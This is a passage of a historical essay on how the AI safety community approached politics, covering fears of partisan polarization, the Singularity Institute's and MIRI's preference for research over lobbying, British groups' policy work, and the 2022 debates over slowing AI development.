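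People drew different lessons from the comparison with climate change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, compared scepticism about AI safety to the scepticism about climate science that had delayed laws. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a veteran campaigner, put the public and the experts on one side of both issues and companies and governments on the other. The campaigner treated the parallel as a reason for activism, whereas most people had drawn the opposite lesson.

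The argument for caution has roughly these steps:

1. If AI risk attracts wide public attention, the two American parties will take opposite sides on it.
2. Once the parties have taken sides, they will block the laws and treaties needed to reduce the danger.
3. The division will be very hard to undo.
4. People who worry about AI should therefore avoid whatever would cause it.

The last step could mean avoiding public attention, by talking quietly to researchers and officials and not campaigning, or it could mean seeking attention while avoiding ties to one political camp. A campaigner who appears on television with a Republican senator one week and a Democratic one the next is avoiding partisan ties but not public attention.

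Avoiding attention makes sense only if attention divides the parties no matter who provides it. The milder advice, to avoid one-sided attention, assumes only that one-sided attention divides them, which the evidence on messengers supports much better. People who quote the climate comparison often confuse the two conclusions.

Someone who accepts the first three steps might still prefer a public campaign. Suppose quiet work has a 10 percent chance of producing a good law, while a campaign has a 40 percent chance if the parties don't divide and a 5 percent chance if they do. The campaign is then the better bet unless the chance of a division is above about 86 percent. If quiet work has a 30 percent chance instead, the campaign is better only when the chance of a division is below about 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the choice depends as much on how well quiet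 work succeeds as on how likely a division is.

### Whether attention divides the parties

Ozone depletion is the best counterexample to the first step. In the 1970s and 1980s, newspapers and television reported widely that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Ronald Reagan, a Republican who disliked regulation, supported a treaty to limit these chemicals, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988.

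The ozone case resembles climate change in almost every respect except cost. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of ozone-depleting chemicals, expected to sell substitutes, and most people would barely notice a different spray can. In the 2013 discussion of elites and AI, a LessWrong member asked whether AI would turn out like those chemicals or like carbon dioxide. By 2026, AI looked closer to carbon dioxide than it had in 2013. Companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and no cheap substitute would let them earn the same profits without building more powerful systems.

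Attention from politicians seems to divide people more than attention from journalists. The political scientist Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators divided more along party lines on subjects the president had put on his agenda. A president's success helps his party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to oppose even a bill that some of its members would otherwise like. This supports a narrower version of the fear, in which publicity about AI risk may do little harm until a president adopts it as a personal cause.

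Some people in the community expected AI risk to divide people no matter how carefully the community behaved, in which case caution could at most delay the split. One commenter predicted that AI would become partisan by the 2028 election just because it would be so prominent, and recommended passing useful laws before then.

### Whether division blocks action

Climate laws have passed despite the division. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided about $370 billion for energy and the climate without any Republican votes. In September of that year, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve a treaty amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. Twenty-one Republicans supported it, partly because American manufacturers wanted to sell the replacements. A technical measure can apparently pass a divided Senate if its sponsors don't make it a test of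 belief in global warming.

One LessWrong commenter went further and called avoiding polarization "a fool's game." The commenter argued that polarization gains the support of half the population, and that the next year's news might then bring victory. The loyalty of one large party would be a big improvement for a cause that almost nobody supports.

Senate rules make this less attractive for AI than for clean energy. The 2022 law consisted mostly of taxes and spending, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. A law that limits AI training or requires a licence for it would normally need 60 votes to end debate, and a treaty would need two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 senators voted, a party with 53 seats would need 7 votes from the other side for the law and 14 for the treaty.

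Laws that only one party supports are also easier to reverse. The July 2025 law ended many of the clean energy subsidies after less than three years. Wind farms already built with the subsidies remain, so the earlier law still had a lasting effect. A limit on AI training would have no similar effect, because companies could start larger training runs as soon as Congress repealed the limit.

Climate change has been less politically divisive in many countries outside the United States. In 2008 the British Parliament passed a law requiring large cuts in emissions, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) compared about two dozen countries and found that the link between conservative views and climate scepticism was strongest in the United States and weak or absent in most of the others. Some members of the AI safety community therefore think the argument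 relies too much on the American case. But the leading AI companies are mostly American, and a treaty without the United States would leave them free to continue. Political division there could therefore matter more for AI than agreement in many other countries.

### Whether a division can be undone

Party divisions sometimes shrink. Crime was a bitter party issue in the 1980s and 1990s, and politicians of both parties competed to promise longer sentences. In December 2018 the Senate voted 87 to 12 for a law that shortened some federal sentences. Conservatives had come to support it for their own reasons, including the cost of prisons and a religious belief in second chances, so they didn't have to admit that liberals had been right.

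This took decades, though, and the division over climate change has lasted more than twenty-five years. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can reasonably treat a split as permanent, and has more reason to fear one than someone who expects it in fifty years. The fear is therefore strongest among people who think little time is left, who are also the least able to wait for quiet methods to work.

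### What silence would achieve

A small group that declines to campaign can't keep other people from talking about AI. Dmytry had expected companies to start the controversy. If they did, the community's silence would only mean that the public heard the companies' version first. Voters who first hear about AI safety as a plot to raise the price of software may never consider the idea fairly. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* expressed a preference for leaving the question to experts, but reluctantly accepted that the public was going to weigh in anyway.

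Silence can also hide a disagreement. In the exchange from early 2020, one participant noted that AI companies had embraced safety concerns, whereas oil companies had attacked climate science. The other replied that the AI companies might have recruited the optimists and intimidated the pessimists, who wanted to slow or stop AI development but lacked the political power to win an open fight. The first participant had assumed that nobody proposed a halt because a halt was obviously unrealistic, and had not considered that people might feel pressure to keep quiet. If a sympathetic insider could misread the silence this way, politicians had little chance of learning that some experts wanted a halt.

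Defenders of quiet work can reply that Congress passes many useful laws with little publicity. When legislators know that voters aren't watching, they can give the other party a success without losing support. This works best for small, technical measures, such as funding for safety testing. A worldwide limit on AI training would cost powerful companies too much to go unnoticed.

### The case against a second cause

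A LessWrong essay from July 2026, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, accepts that the movement can't stay out of politics but argues for limiting which political causes it takes up. It compares people who warn about AI to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, and between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder whether the asteroid is a real threat if she has time to post about zoning.

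The essay separates politics that the cause requires, such as licences, treaties and controls on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East. Each unrelated opinion drives away some listeners and gains nothing for AI safety, and the whole movement shares the loss. The author proposes three rules:

- AI safety organisations should take no official position on anything else, and should not endorse candidates except perhaps over AI safety.
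- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more that person should keep quiet about other causes.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate supporters on both the left and the right.

The author blames the split over climate change on industries that deliberately labelled the issue left-wing, on remedies that resembled what the left already wanted, and on activists who took up every other fashionable cause. Good evidence supports the first two explanations, but the third fits the timing poorly. The gap in the Gallup polls had already reached 41 points by 2010. Greta Thunberg began her school strikes in 2018, and the Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with promises on jobs and health care, became prominent only after that year's elections. Unrelated causes may have confirmed Republicans' suspicions, but most of the division was already there.

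Commenters on the essay raised other objections. One pointed to the free software campaigner Richard Stallman, who posts about dozens of subjects and is still obviously concerned about the climate. Another said that many people in AI safety see the other problems as products of the same failure to cooperate, so the main cause is harder to separate from a hobby than the essay claims. For example, someone who believes that bad institutions cause both housing shortages and reckless AI development would not see housing as a distraction.

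The sharpest disagreement was over whether to join the left. One commenter thought the community had missed one of its biggest opportunities by being reluctant to do so. The commenter argued that people worried about AI had joined companies racing one another, and that left-wing allies would have made them warier of the profit motive. The author replied that much of the left thought AI was a fraud that did not work, and so rejected the movement's central claim. Republicans also held power in Washington, and several of their politicians, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, had expressed serious concern about AI.

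The essay's rules could not guarantee neutrality, as its author partly recognised. A demand to regulate technology companies sounds left-wing to many Americans, and a promise to beat China sounds right-wing, even when the speaker has only ever talked about AI. Building support in both parties helps with this problem, unlike staying silent on other issues such as zoning. A Republican who hears the demand for regulation from a Republican senator has less reason to see it as a Democratic position.

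## What the organisations did instead of politics, 2009 to 2014

Unlike people arguing about politics on LessWrong, the staff of the Singularity Institute had to decide how to spend about half a million dollars a year. They explained their decisions in plans, interviews and published conversations. Between 2009 and 2014 they concentrated on research, conferences, recruitment and fundraising. Critics and LessWrong members suggested political work several times, and the replies they got are the best evidence of why the institute did so little of it.

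### Research, conferences and donors

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) set out three aims: to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, to attract more people and money, and to run the institute better. Staff planned to look for researchers at universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests. They hoped to find supporters through LessWrong, which by their count had over 100,000 visitors a month. The Singularity Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and was starting to make a profit.

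Six months earlier, staff had described similar work to Karnofsky. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and Jasen Murray ran a programme for visiting fellows that cost about $15,000 a month and almost paid for itself through donations. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that the group was good at judging evidence. The staff called getting more people interested "evangelism", but they wanted those people for a future team that would build a Friendly AI.

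In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised against donating to the institute. He distinguished AI tools from AI agents, which act by themselves. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and lets the driver decide. He expected people to build tools by default, and thought that a programmer who released a dangerous agent to gain power would be too reckless to use a theory of Friendliness. He therefore preferred security measures that would stop such people. Governments are the obvious bodies to enforce such measures, so his criticism gave the institute a reason to take an interest in law.

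Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become executive director, accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's past competence. In early 2013 he moved the institute's focus from strategy to technical research, not to law. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript of a conversation from October 2013 in which he and Yudkowsky discussed their plans with Karnofsky, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser explained there that nobody else was doing the technical work, and that it attracted more capable people and more interest from academics. He was content to leave strategy and community-building to other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute.

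### Persuading AI researchers in private

In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series of posts about what donors' money could achieve at the institute. In one of them, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, he proposed talking with leading scientists whose work might lead to general AI. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

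He had given his reasons that April in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Muehlhauser believed that a few people did the most promising work on general AI, and that key discoveries might come years or decades later if some of them stopped. He argued that someone else would eventually have discovered general relativity without Einstein, but perhaps a few decades later.

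The institute was also studying scientists who had stopped or paused dangerous work, to find out what had changed their minds. Joseph Rotblat's example is discouraging, because after he left the Manhattan Project his colleagues carried on and tested an atomic bomb within a year. Paul Berg joined a voluntary pause in genetic engineering research in the 1970s. The pause held because nearly the whole profession observed it, and the US government issued safety guidelines soon afterwards. Berg's example suggests that private persuasion works better when officials are ready to turn an agreement among scientists into rules.

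Readers disagreed about the plan. One supported it because Google seemed much more likely than the institute to develop powerful AI. Another feared that clumsy arguments would lead Google's researchers to associate AI safety with cranks. A third thought the institute should start with the few scientists who already sympathised, because they could explain how to persuade the others.

### Public advocacy

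Hibbard had been asking for a public campaign for years. He worried more about AI that obeyed a rich and powerful few than about AI that escaped everyone's control. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that companies would design AI for profit and governments would design it for power, whatever their researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone else. He again called for a "broad political movement" in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005).

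In 2012 Hibbard asked Muehlhauser how they could create such a movement. Muehlhauser hoped that the Summit and *Facing the Singularity*, his online introduction to the subject, would help educate the public. But he doubted this would help much because, judging from history, he thought the public might not make wise decisions about such complex information. He added that well-educated experts might do no better.

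Hibbard replied that the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements had all had some success. His examples weaken Muehlhauser's objection, since most drivers who wanted seat belts could not have designed one. Voters don't need to know how to test a product to demand that companies test it. Hibbard was not asking the public to choose between technical designs for AI, where Muehlhauser's doubt would make more sense.

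The institute did seek publicity. Its 2011 plan included approaching National Public Radio, the technology site Gizmodo and documentary makers, and producing videos about its mission. Staff wanted the audience to learn about AI, donate or join the research, so the publicity was closer to recruitment than to advocacy.

In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, from November 2012, Muehlhauser advised readers to build "a community / a movement" because groups can achieve more than individuals. He suggested starting a LessWrong group, joining a student group or helping with an event like the Summit. In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said more explicitly that he wanted "a community of people who do research work", not people who would influence somebody else.

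Commenters on Muehlhauser's 2012 post about persuading researchers also discussed a campaign. One thought that appealing directly to the public was the more obvious approach. Another asked whether hostile public opinion would merely drive dangerous research underground or make researchers more careful about what they said. The first replied that organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors. Someone else said the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films had already been a good attempt at swaying public opinion.

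The clearest refusals concern public education. Muehlhauser questioned its value in 2012, and in 2013 he told ColonelMustard that the institute's four-page pamphlet had achieved nothing. That failure suggests another pamphlet would achieve little, but it is weak evidence about a campaign with allies, a budget and a specific demand.

### Coalitions with activist movements

In 2012 Hibbard suggested building a movement on existing concerns about information technology, including privacy and the fate of workers whose skills became obsolete. Privacy groups and trade unions already had members, lawyers and contacts in government. Muehlhauser did not take up the suggestion, and in his next message he returned to the technical problem of getting a machine to learn human values.

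In the 2011 plan, the institute's staff wanted closer ties with humanists, promoters of critical thinking, and people interested in "optimal philanthropy", an early name for what became effective altruism. Staff chose these groups because their members shared many of the institute's values and might become donors or researchers, but did not plan a joint campaign with them.

People at a workshop after the 2011 Summit came closer to considering activists. *AI Risk and Opportunity* reports that they asked whether they could convert environmentalists into people concerned with existential risk. A commenter who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute answered that this would be easy for extreme global warming but difficult for AI. The commenter also doubted that it would be useful, and expected smaller, more tightly focused pressure groups to do much better.

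In its question, the workshop treated environmentalists as possible recruits. Coalition partners, by contrast, keep their own causes, as the organisations that campaigned against landmines did. An environmental group worried about the electricity used by large AI projects could support a law requiring companies to report them, even if its members thought human extinction was far-fetched.

No statement from these years shows the institute turning down an offer from an activist group or making an offer to one. The institute appears not to have tried to form coalitions. Its staff may have had good reasons to avoid them, but nobody had to explain those reasons.

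### Engagement with legislators

The institute's earliest known statement on legislation is also its most hostile. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone tried to get Congress to regulate AI, the resulting rules would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard quoted this prediction in 2003, along with Yudkowsky's argument that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard said it was dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions in this way.

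The institute asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that officials could enforce, and he supplied one. He also mentioned that people on a mailing list about superhuman AI had been discussing testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee, so at least one legislator was paying attention to related subjects by 2003. Hibbard still accused the institute's members of contempt for the democratic process.

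He complained again before the first Singularity Summit, writing in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that none of the speakers seemed likely to advocate regulating intelligent machines. He asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, whom he considered the obvious choice. One person suggested that he submit questions to the Summit, and he sent two messages.

By 2011 the institute's attitude was less settled. Muehlhauser listed as an open question how people working on AI safety should interact with governments and companies. The 2011 workshop participants asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that researchers could work on Friendly AI slowly, which would presumably require help from governments. But the August 2011 strategic plan included no meetings with officials, testimony or draft laws.

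In April 2012, Muehlhauser discussed an ambitious policy with Hibbard, in which governments would treat superhuman AI as a weapon of mass destruction. This might make it harder to build, but Muehlhauser immediately saw that governments that took AI so seriously might start an arms race and build it sooner. Hibbard thought politics was unavoidable in any case, because even if researchers discovered how to make AI safe, somebody would have to make every company and army use the safe design.

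A reader of Muehlhauser's series on risk reduction wanted large government funding instead of regulation, and wanted the institute and other supporters of Friendly AI to direct how officials spent it. Legislators would have had to place a lot of trust in an institute they had probably never heard of.

### The discussion "AI Policy?"

After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in June 2013, a LessWrong member asked in the discussion *AI Policy?* whether any policy was worth lobbying for to improve humanity's chances with AI. Little seemed possible in the near term, because human-level AI was still far off, which made it hard to write good laws or convince anyone that they mattered.

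The member expected government to matter more later. Snowden had shown how badly people keep secrets, so a determined US government could probably find a secret AI project and shut it down. Companies might lobby against this or move their research abroad. The member concluded that people who worried about AI ignored the government "at our peril".

Most of the objections were practical:

- Anyone with an ordinary computer can write software, so governments cannot prevent secret research.
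- The United States could not even stop Chinese hackers who attacked American targets, and would find a Chinese AI project just as hard to stop.
- Many people are unsure what political advocacy achieves even in the short run, so its effect on distant AI is harder still to predict.
- Politics might change beyond recognition before advanced AI arrived, which would make planning for it like asking ancient Rome to prepare for nuclear weapons.

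The member answered the first objection by pointing out that some software needs a large team, and that a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. This is a good reply if advanced AI needs hundreds of engineers, but it fails if a few people can build it on cheap computers, as Yudkowsky had feared in his 2006 draft.

Readers made a few positive suggestions. One thought policies should address dangers in the order they would probably arrive, adjusted for how likely and how severe they were. By this rule, a law against letting a crude AI launch nuclear weapons might come before any law on superhuman AI. Another considered compulsory ethics classes for computer science students but feared the classes would end up teaching them not to copy films.

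The language of the norm appeared once, after a reader suggested regulating automated share trading. The reader cited the science fiction writer David Brin, who thought trading programs might develop into AI indifferent to people. Another reader called Brin's article a "mindkilling political rant", and a third asked for an argument instead of insults. Others gave better objections. One pointed out that programs forced to trade more slowly would have time for more complex reasoning, so the rule might encourage the kind of AI Brin feared.

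People doubted that lobbying would work, which is a different objection from the one in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. Nobody told the member who started the discussion that lobbying was off-limits.

### MIRI's study of policy-makers

At about the same time, Jonah Sinick researched a related question for MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). He looked for past events that might show how officials would respond to advanced AI. A useful comparison would be a danger that arrived at an unpredictable time, required careful preparation and international cooperation, and threatened the officials themselves.

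MIRI judged climate change a poor comparison because most of the harm was expected to fall on poor people in poor countries, so officials had less personal reason to prevent it than they would have with AI. The 2008 financial crisis seemed a closer comparison. It hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it, partly because they were overconfident and partly because no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick took this as a small but significant reason to doubt that officials would manage AI well.

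The evidence was thin. Sinick relied on a single book for the financial crisis and had read only part of a book on the ozone layer, where he thought officials might have acted surprisingly fast. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

It was also studying policy-makers without talking to them. A pessimistic answer would not have shown that talking to them was useless. For example, if officials tend to neglect a danger because no department is responsible for it, an outside group can ask a minister to assign it to one.

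### What the Oxford and Cambridge groups did

If the no-politics norm kept the Singularity Institute away from government, similar groups outside LessWrong's culture should have engaged more. Some British groups did, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that spent about a year around 2014 discussing policy with British civil servants, politicians and party advisers. It came up with hundreds of policy options and found that many still needed groundwork before they could win majority support. Senior officials read its report on unprecedented technological risks, and the government's chief scientist invited it to contribute a chapter on existential risk to his annual report.

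Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that chapter, which appeared in November 2014. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk contributed a shorter piece to the same report. Price had founded the Cambridge centre in 2012 with Martin Rees, who already sat in the House of Lords, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute. The centre had very few staff before 2015, so its record up to then is weak evidence of its attitude to politics.

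This comparison is a poor test of the norm because the British groups worked on AI and on dangers that officials already took seriously, such as engineered pandemics. They also had the prestige of old universities, and the chief scientist invited them. Most of the evidence of formal contact comes from 2014, when the subject was better known than in 2011. In early 2012, the commenter who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute still listed getting "in contact with policy makers" as something donations could help achieve.

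The groups also held different beliefs about AI. According to the same commenter, people at the Future of Humanity Institute put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe this century at perhaps 10 to 20 percent and were less convinced than the Singularity Institute that a fast takeoff was inevitable. Someone who thinks takeoff may be slow has more reason to talk to governments, whatever they believe about politics and bias.

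The British groups also had ties to LessWrong's culture. The Future of Humanity Institute had started Overcoming Bias, and many effective altruists read LessWrong. Their meetings with officials therefore show that people could share much of the culture and still engage with government, but not whether people who had never heard of the norm would have engaged more. A fair test would need a small American group that expected a fast takeoff but had no connection with LessWrong. Such a group may not have existed, since in 2011 the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

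### Nine possible explanations

The table gives the evidence that would support each explanation for the institute's lack of political work, and what people are known to have said at the time.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Statements from the time |
|---|---|---|
| The no-politics norm | Staff decline political work because it would damage their thinking | None known from staff |
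| The strategic argument | Staff say that technical work by a small group matters more | Several from staff |
| Fear of a partisan split | Staff avoid attention so that the parties won't divide | Forum members only |
| Fear of speeding up a race | Staff hesitate to alert governments | One from the director, in 2012 |
| Expected ridicule | Staff postpone contact with officials until they seem more credible | Concern about researchers and donors, not officials |
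| Long timelines | Staff say that it is too early for laws | Forum members only |
| Tiny budgets | Staff would do political work if they had more money | Their spending plans suggest otherwise |
| Libertarian leanings | Staff oppose regulation in principle | Indirect signs only |
| Tax law | Staff cite the limits on lobbying | None known |

The reasons people gave when they made a decision deserve more weight than a motive someone suggests years later, though an explanation nobody wrote down can still be true.

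### Money, tax law and ridicule

The institute had too little money to hire a lobbyist, but it didn't want one either. In February 2011 Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to more activity, and staff replied that they had no immediate plans for the extra money. That August they said they would use an extra $500,000 a year to hire two more researchers, run a summer programme for gifted mathematics students, offer large prizes for solving problems, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. None of this involved government, though one salary would have paid for someone to meet congressional staff.

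Tax law was not much of an obstacle to lobbying. An American charity can choose to have its lobbying limit set by a fixed formula, which is 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes and 15 percent of the next $500,000. At the institute's 2010 level of spending, the limit would have been about $120,000, more than it paid any employee. Only a quarter of that could have gone on urging the public to contact legislators, so the law would have restricted a mass campaign more than lobbying legislators directly. Research and general briefings usually don't count as lobbying.

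Some people in the community did fear ridicule. The commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute's circle thought anything that made AI risk look like a subject for cranks was bad publicity. The Singularity Institute's staff expected academic publications to improve their credibility, which would help them raise money and work with talented researchers. They did not say it would also help them in Washington, as they might have if embarrassment had been keeping them from officials.

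### Timelines, races and party politics

The member who started "AI Policy?" gave long timelines as a reason for the lack of useful policies. Yudkowsky also spoke in 2013 of a dangerous project that might exist "30 years from now", but he did not argue against legislation on that basis. Long timelines are a good reason not to write a detailed law about machines that nobody can describe, but they do not justify putting off slower work, such as getting to know officials.

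Muehlhauser's worry about an arms race is a better-documented reason for caution, and history supports it. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States built one itself. "AI Policy?" similarly suggests that a government convinced of AI's importance would have a lot of money to spend on developing it. This worry is a reason not to tell governments how powerful AI could become, but a weaker reason not to ask them to fund safety research. Muehlhauser presented it as a possible drawback of one policy and did not say it had stopped him from approaching anyone.

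MIRI's own documents give even less support to the idea that staff feared a partisan split. In 2013 MIRI examined climate change and gave several reasons why it was unlike AI, including who would suffer and how severe the damage would be. None involved political parties. If staff had avoided officials because they feared another partisan fight over science, this comparison was an obvious place to mention it.

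### Libertarian leanings

Libertarians made up roughly a quarter to a third of respondents to the LessWrong surveys, and the institute's largest donor, Peter Thiel, was also a libertarian. In a 2009 essay, he urged libertarians to escape politics through technology, naming the internet, outer space and settlements at sea as possible routes. People at the 2011 workshop asked whether they could do Friendly AI research on a seastead, a floating settlement outside any country's control. The commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute's circle argued that if governments cared enough about AI for it to matter where the research happened, a small group at sea would probably not be the one to build it.

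The question about seasteads suggests that some supporters preferred to avoid governments rather than influence them, but it does not show that this attitude decided the institute's policy. In his 2001 remark about Congress, Yudkowsky predicted that the rules would be bad, and a social democrat with a low opinion of Congress could also have predicted that. No known document shows Thiel asking the institute to stay out of politics.

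### The strategic argument

The best-supported explanation is that the staff thought politics was the wrong tool. They believed a small, able team might determine the outcome, and they acted on that belief. In 2012 Muehlhauser called the shortage of good safety researchers his biggest problem, and in 2013 Yudkowsky still held to the local strategy.

This also answers a question that Hibbard asked in *Open Source AI*, a workshop paper from 2007 or later. He found the institute's political position "puzzling", because it wanted strict constraints on AI but seemed to despise the governments that could enforce them. He wondered whether the institute meant to create a Friendly AI that would take control before governments could react, which was close to Yudkowsky's 2006 plan.

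People's views on politics also tended to follow their views on takeoff speed. Hibbard expected years or even decades between human-level AI and an explosive rise in its intelligence, which would give democratic governments time to respond. When Hibbard argued with the institute in 2003, Ben Goertzel suggested that their disagreement was largely about how quickly the change would come. Each side could reach its conclusion from its view of takeoff speed, without a theory of how politics affects thinking.

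The strategic argument explains why technical work came first, but not why the institute made time for a nutrition panel, rationality books and a summer camp rather than politics. Staff justified these projects as ways to find talent or prove their competence. A few meetings with legislators would have cost less than some of these projects and might also have brought the institute credibility.

### The no-politics norm

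Among staff members, Muehlhauser came closest to the norm with his doubt about educating the public. But he worried that voters would misjudge AI, not that campaigning would make his own staff less rational. The clearest example from LessWrong is a reply to Paul Crowley's 2009 post *The mind-killer*. The commenter suspected that only a small percentage of people, even on LessWrong, could learn anything useful about the politics of existential risk from the kind of discussion Crowley had proposed.

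Yudkowsky dismissed regulation in 2001, six years before *Politics is the Mind-Killer* and eight years before LessWrong existed, so the norm can't have started this attitude, though it could have reinforced it later.

The norm also did not prevent people from discussing laws on AI. On LessWrong in 2012, Muehlhauser published Hibbard's call for a political movement, and readers praised the exchange. One reader shared Hibbard's fear of an AI that would serve only the most powerful 1 percent of humanity. When the institute's staff turned down ideas of this kind, they gave reasons other than the norm against politics.

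A norm against politics can also affect who joins an organisation, even if nobody there mentions it. The institute recruited through LessWrong, where readers had made a newcomer apologise for suggesting that they get involved with Occupy. Someone with lobbying experience might have seen that thread and gone elsewhere, while a mathematician who disliked politics might have felt at home. After several years, the institute could have had many people who could prove theorems and nobody who knew how to get a meeting with a senator. To test this, a historian would need to know who left LessWrong or never applied to the institute, and why, but the published documents record only the people who stayed.

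## The turn to open campaigning, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people who worried about AI risk. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the nonprofit the year before. The organisers kept journalists out so that researchers could speak freely. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter on AI safety that came out of the meeting, and within a year both had helped found OpenAI.

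### The inside game, 2015 to 2021

For the next six years the community mostly sought influence through private contact with researchers, companies and officials instead of public campaigns. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives a hostile but detailed account of this approach. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board.

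Other people went into government. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, co-chaired the task force that wrote a US national plan for AI research in 2016. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, with money from Open Philanthropy. He later became president of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance.

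The community was already far from avoiding politics. It was working with officials, though it had not taken up public advocacy or coalitions with activist movements. The no-politics norm did not rule out this work, because someone can advise a government on computer chips without arguing about parties in public. People who feared a partisan split could also be comfortable with it, since few voters read think-tank reports.

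Few of these people asked anyone to slow AI down. LessWrong's *AI Governance* page lists posts by some early exceptions. In May 2019 Wei Dai asked where people were discussing global coordination for AI safety. In November 2020 Otto Barten asked whether humanity should postpone general AI until it was safe. People could raise the idea on LessWrong, but it didn't excite many readers. Barten's post has a score of 27.

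### The post by "lc", April 2022

That changed in the spring of 2022. On 1 April Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", because he no longer expected anyone to make AI safe in time. Many readers took his despair seriously, even though he posted it on April Fools' Day. Four days later a pseudonymous member called lc published "What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like", which now has 694 points.

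lc thought that people who had lost hope of making AI safe should try to stop others from building it, for example by persuading the leading researchers to quit. lc added that the community seemed to treat the subject as almost taboo. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, another LessWrong post from that spring, argued that MIRI could have continued its own technical work while telling everyone else to try something different.

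One LessWrong writer warned against approaching researchers this way. If a stranger accused a scientist of hastening the apocalypse, the writer argued, the scientist would tell the stranger to go away and would later ignore better arguments because they sounded familiar. The writer wanted people to treat AI researchers as future allies. A reader had raised the same worry about Muehlhauser's plan in 2012.

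### Alexander's case for staying friends

Scott Alexander took up the question that August on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and called it the one readers most often asked him about AI safety. In the essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as a recording on 9 August, he imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety really worked like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to advance AI.

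He first set out the case for hostility. People could glare a little at friends who took jobs advancing AI, or push for regulation. They wouldn't need to trust the regulators, because even clumsy rules can hold an industry back, as he thought American restrictions on nuclear power had done. He ruled out anything violent or illegal because it would cost the movement all its support.

Then he explained why most people in AI safety did none of this. People who worried about AI had founded the leading companies, partly in order to make AI safe. His first example was Shane Legg of DeepMind, whom Muehlhauser had wanted to persuade in 2012. Katja Grace, who disagreed with Alexander, later summarised his objections to slowing AI:

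- Pressure from the safety community would mostly slow American companies and the more careful ones, so less careful people would build advanced AI first.
- Avoiding such a race would take agreement among countries that are large, frightening and hard to talk to.
- Campaigning would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill helps to ensure that the companies take safety seriously.

The strength of the third objection depends on what the friendship achieves. A safety researcher who can get a company to delay a dangerous product for six months has much more to lose than one who gets invited to parties but never changes a decision.

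### Grace's reply, December 2022

Grace (2022) replied on 22 December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which has 556 points on LessWrong and 339 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Her first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" right, though she didn't claim to know. She objected that people around her had dismissed the idea without thinking about it much.

She told the story as an imaginary conversation. Some people decide to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the first group answers that coordinating so many people would be delusional. She argued that people had a double standard about ambition. They met enormous difficulties in technical work with enormous effort, but took the same difficulties in political work as a reason not to start.

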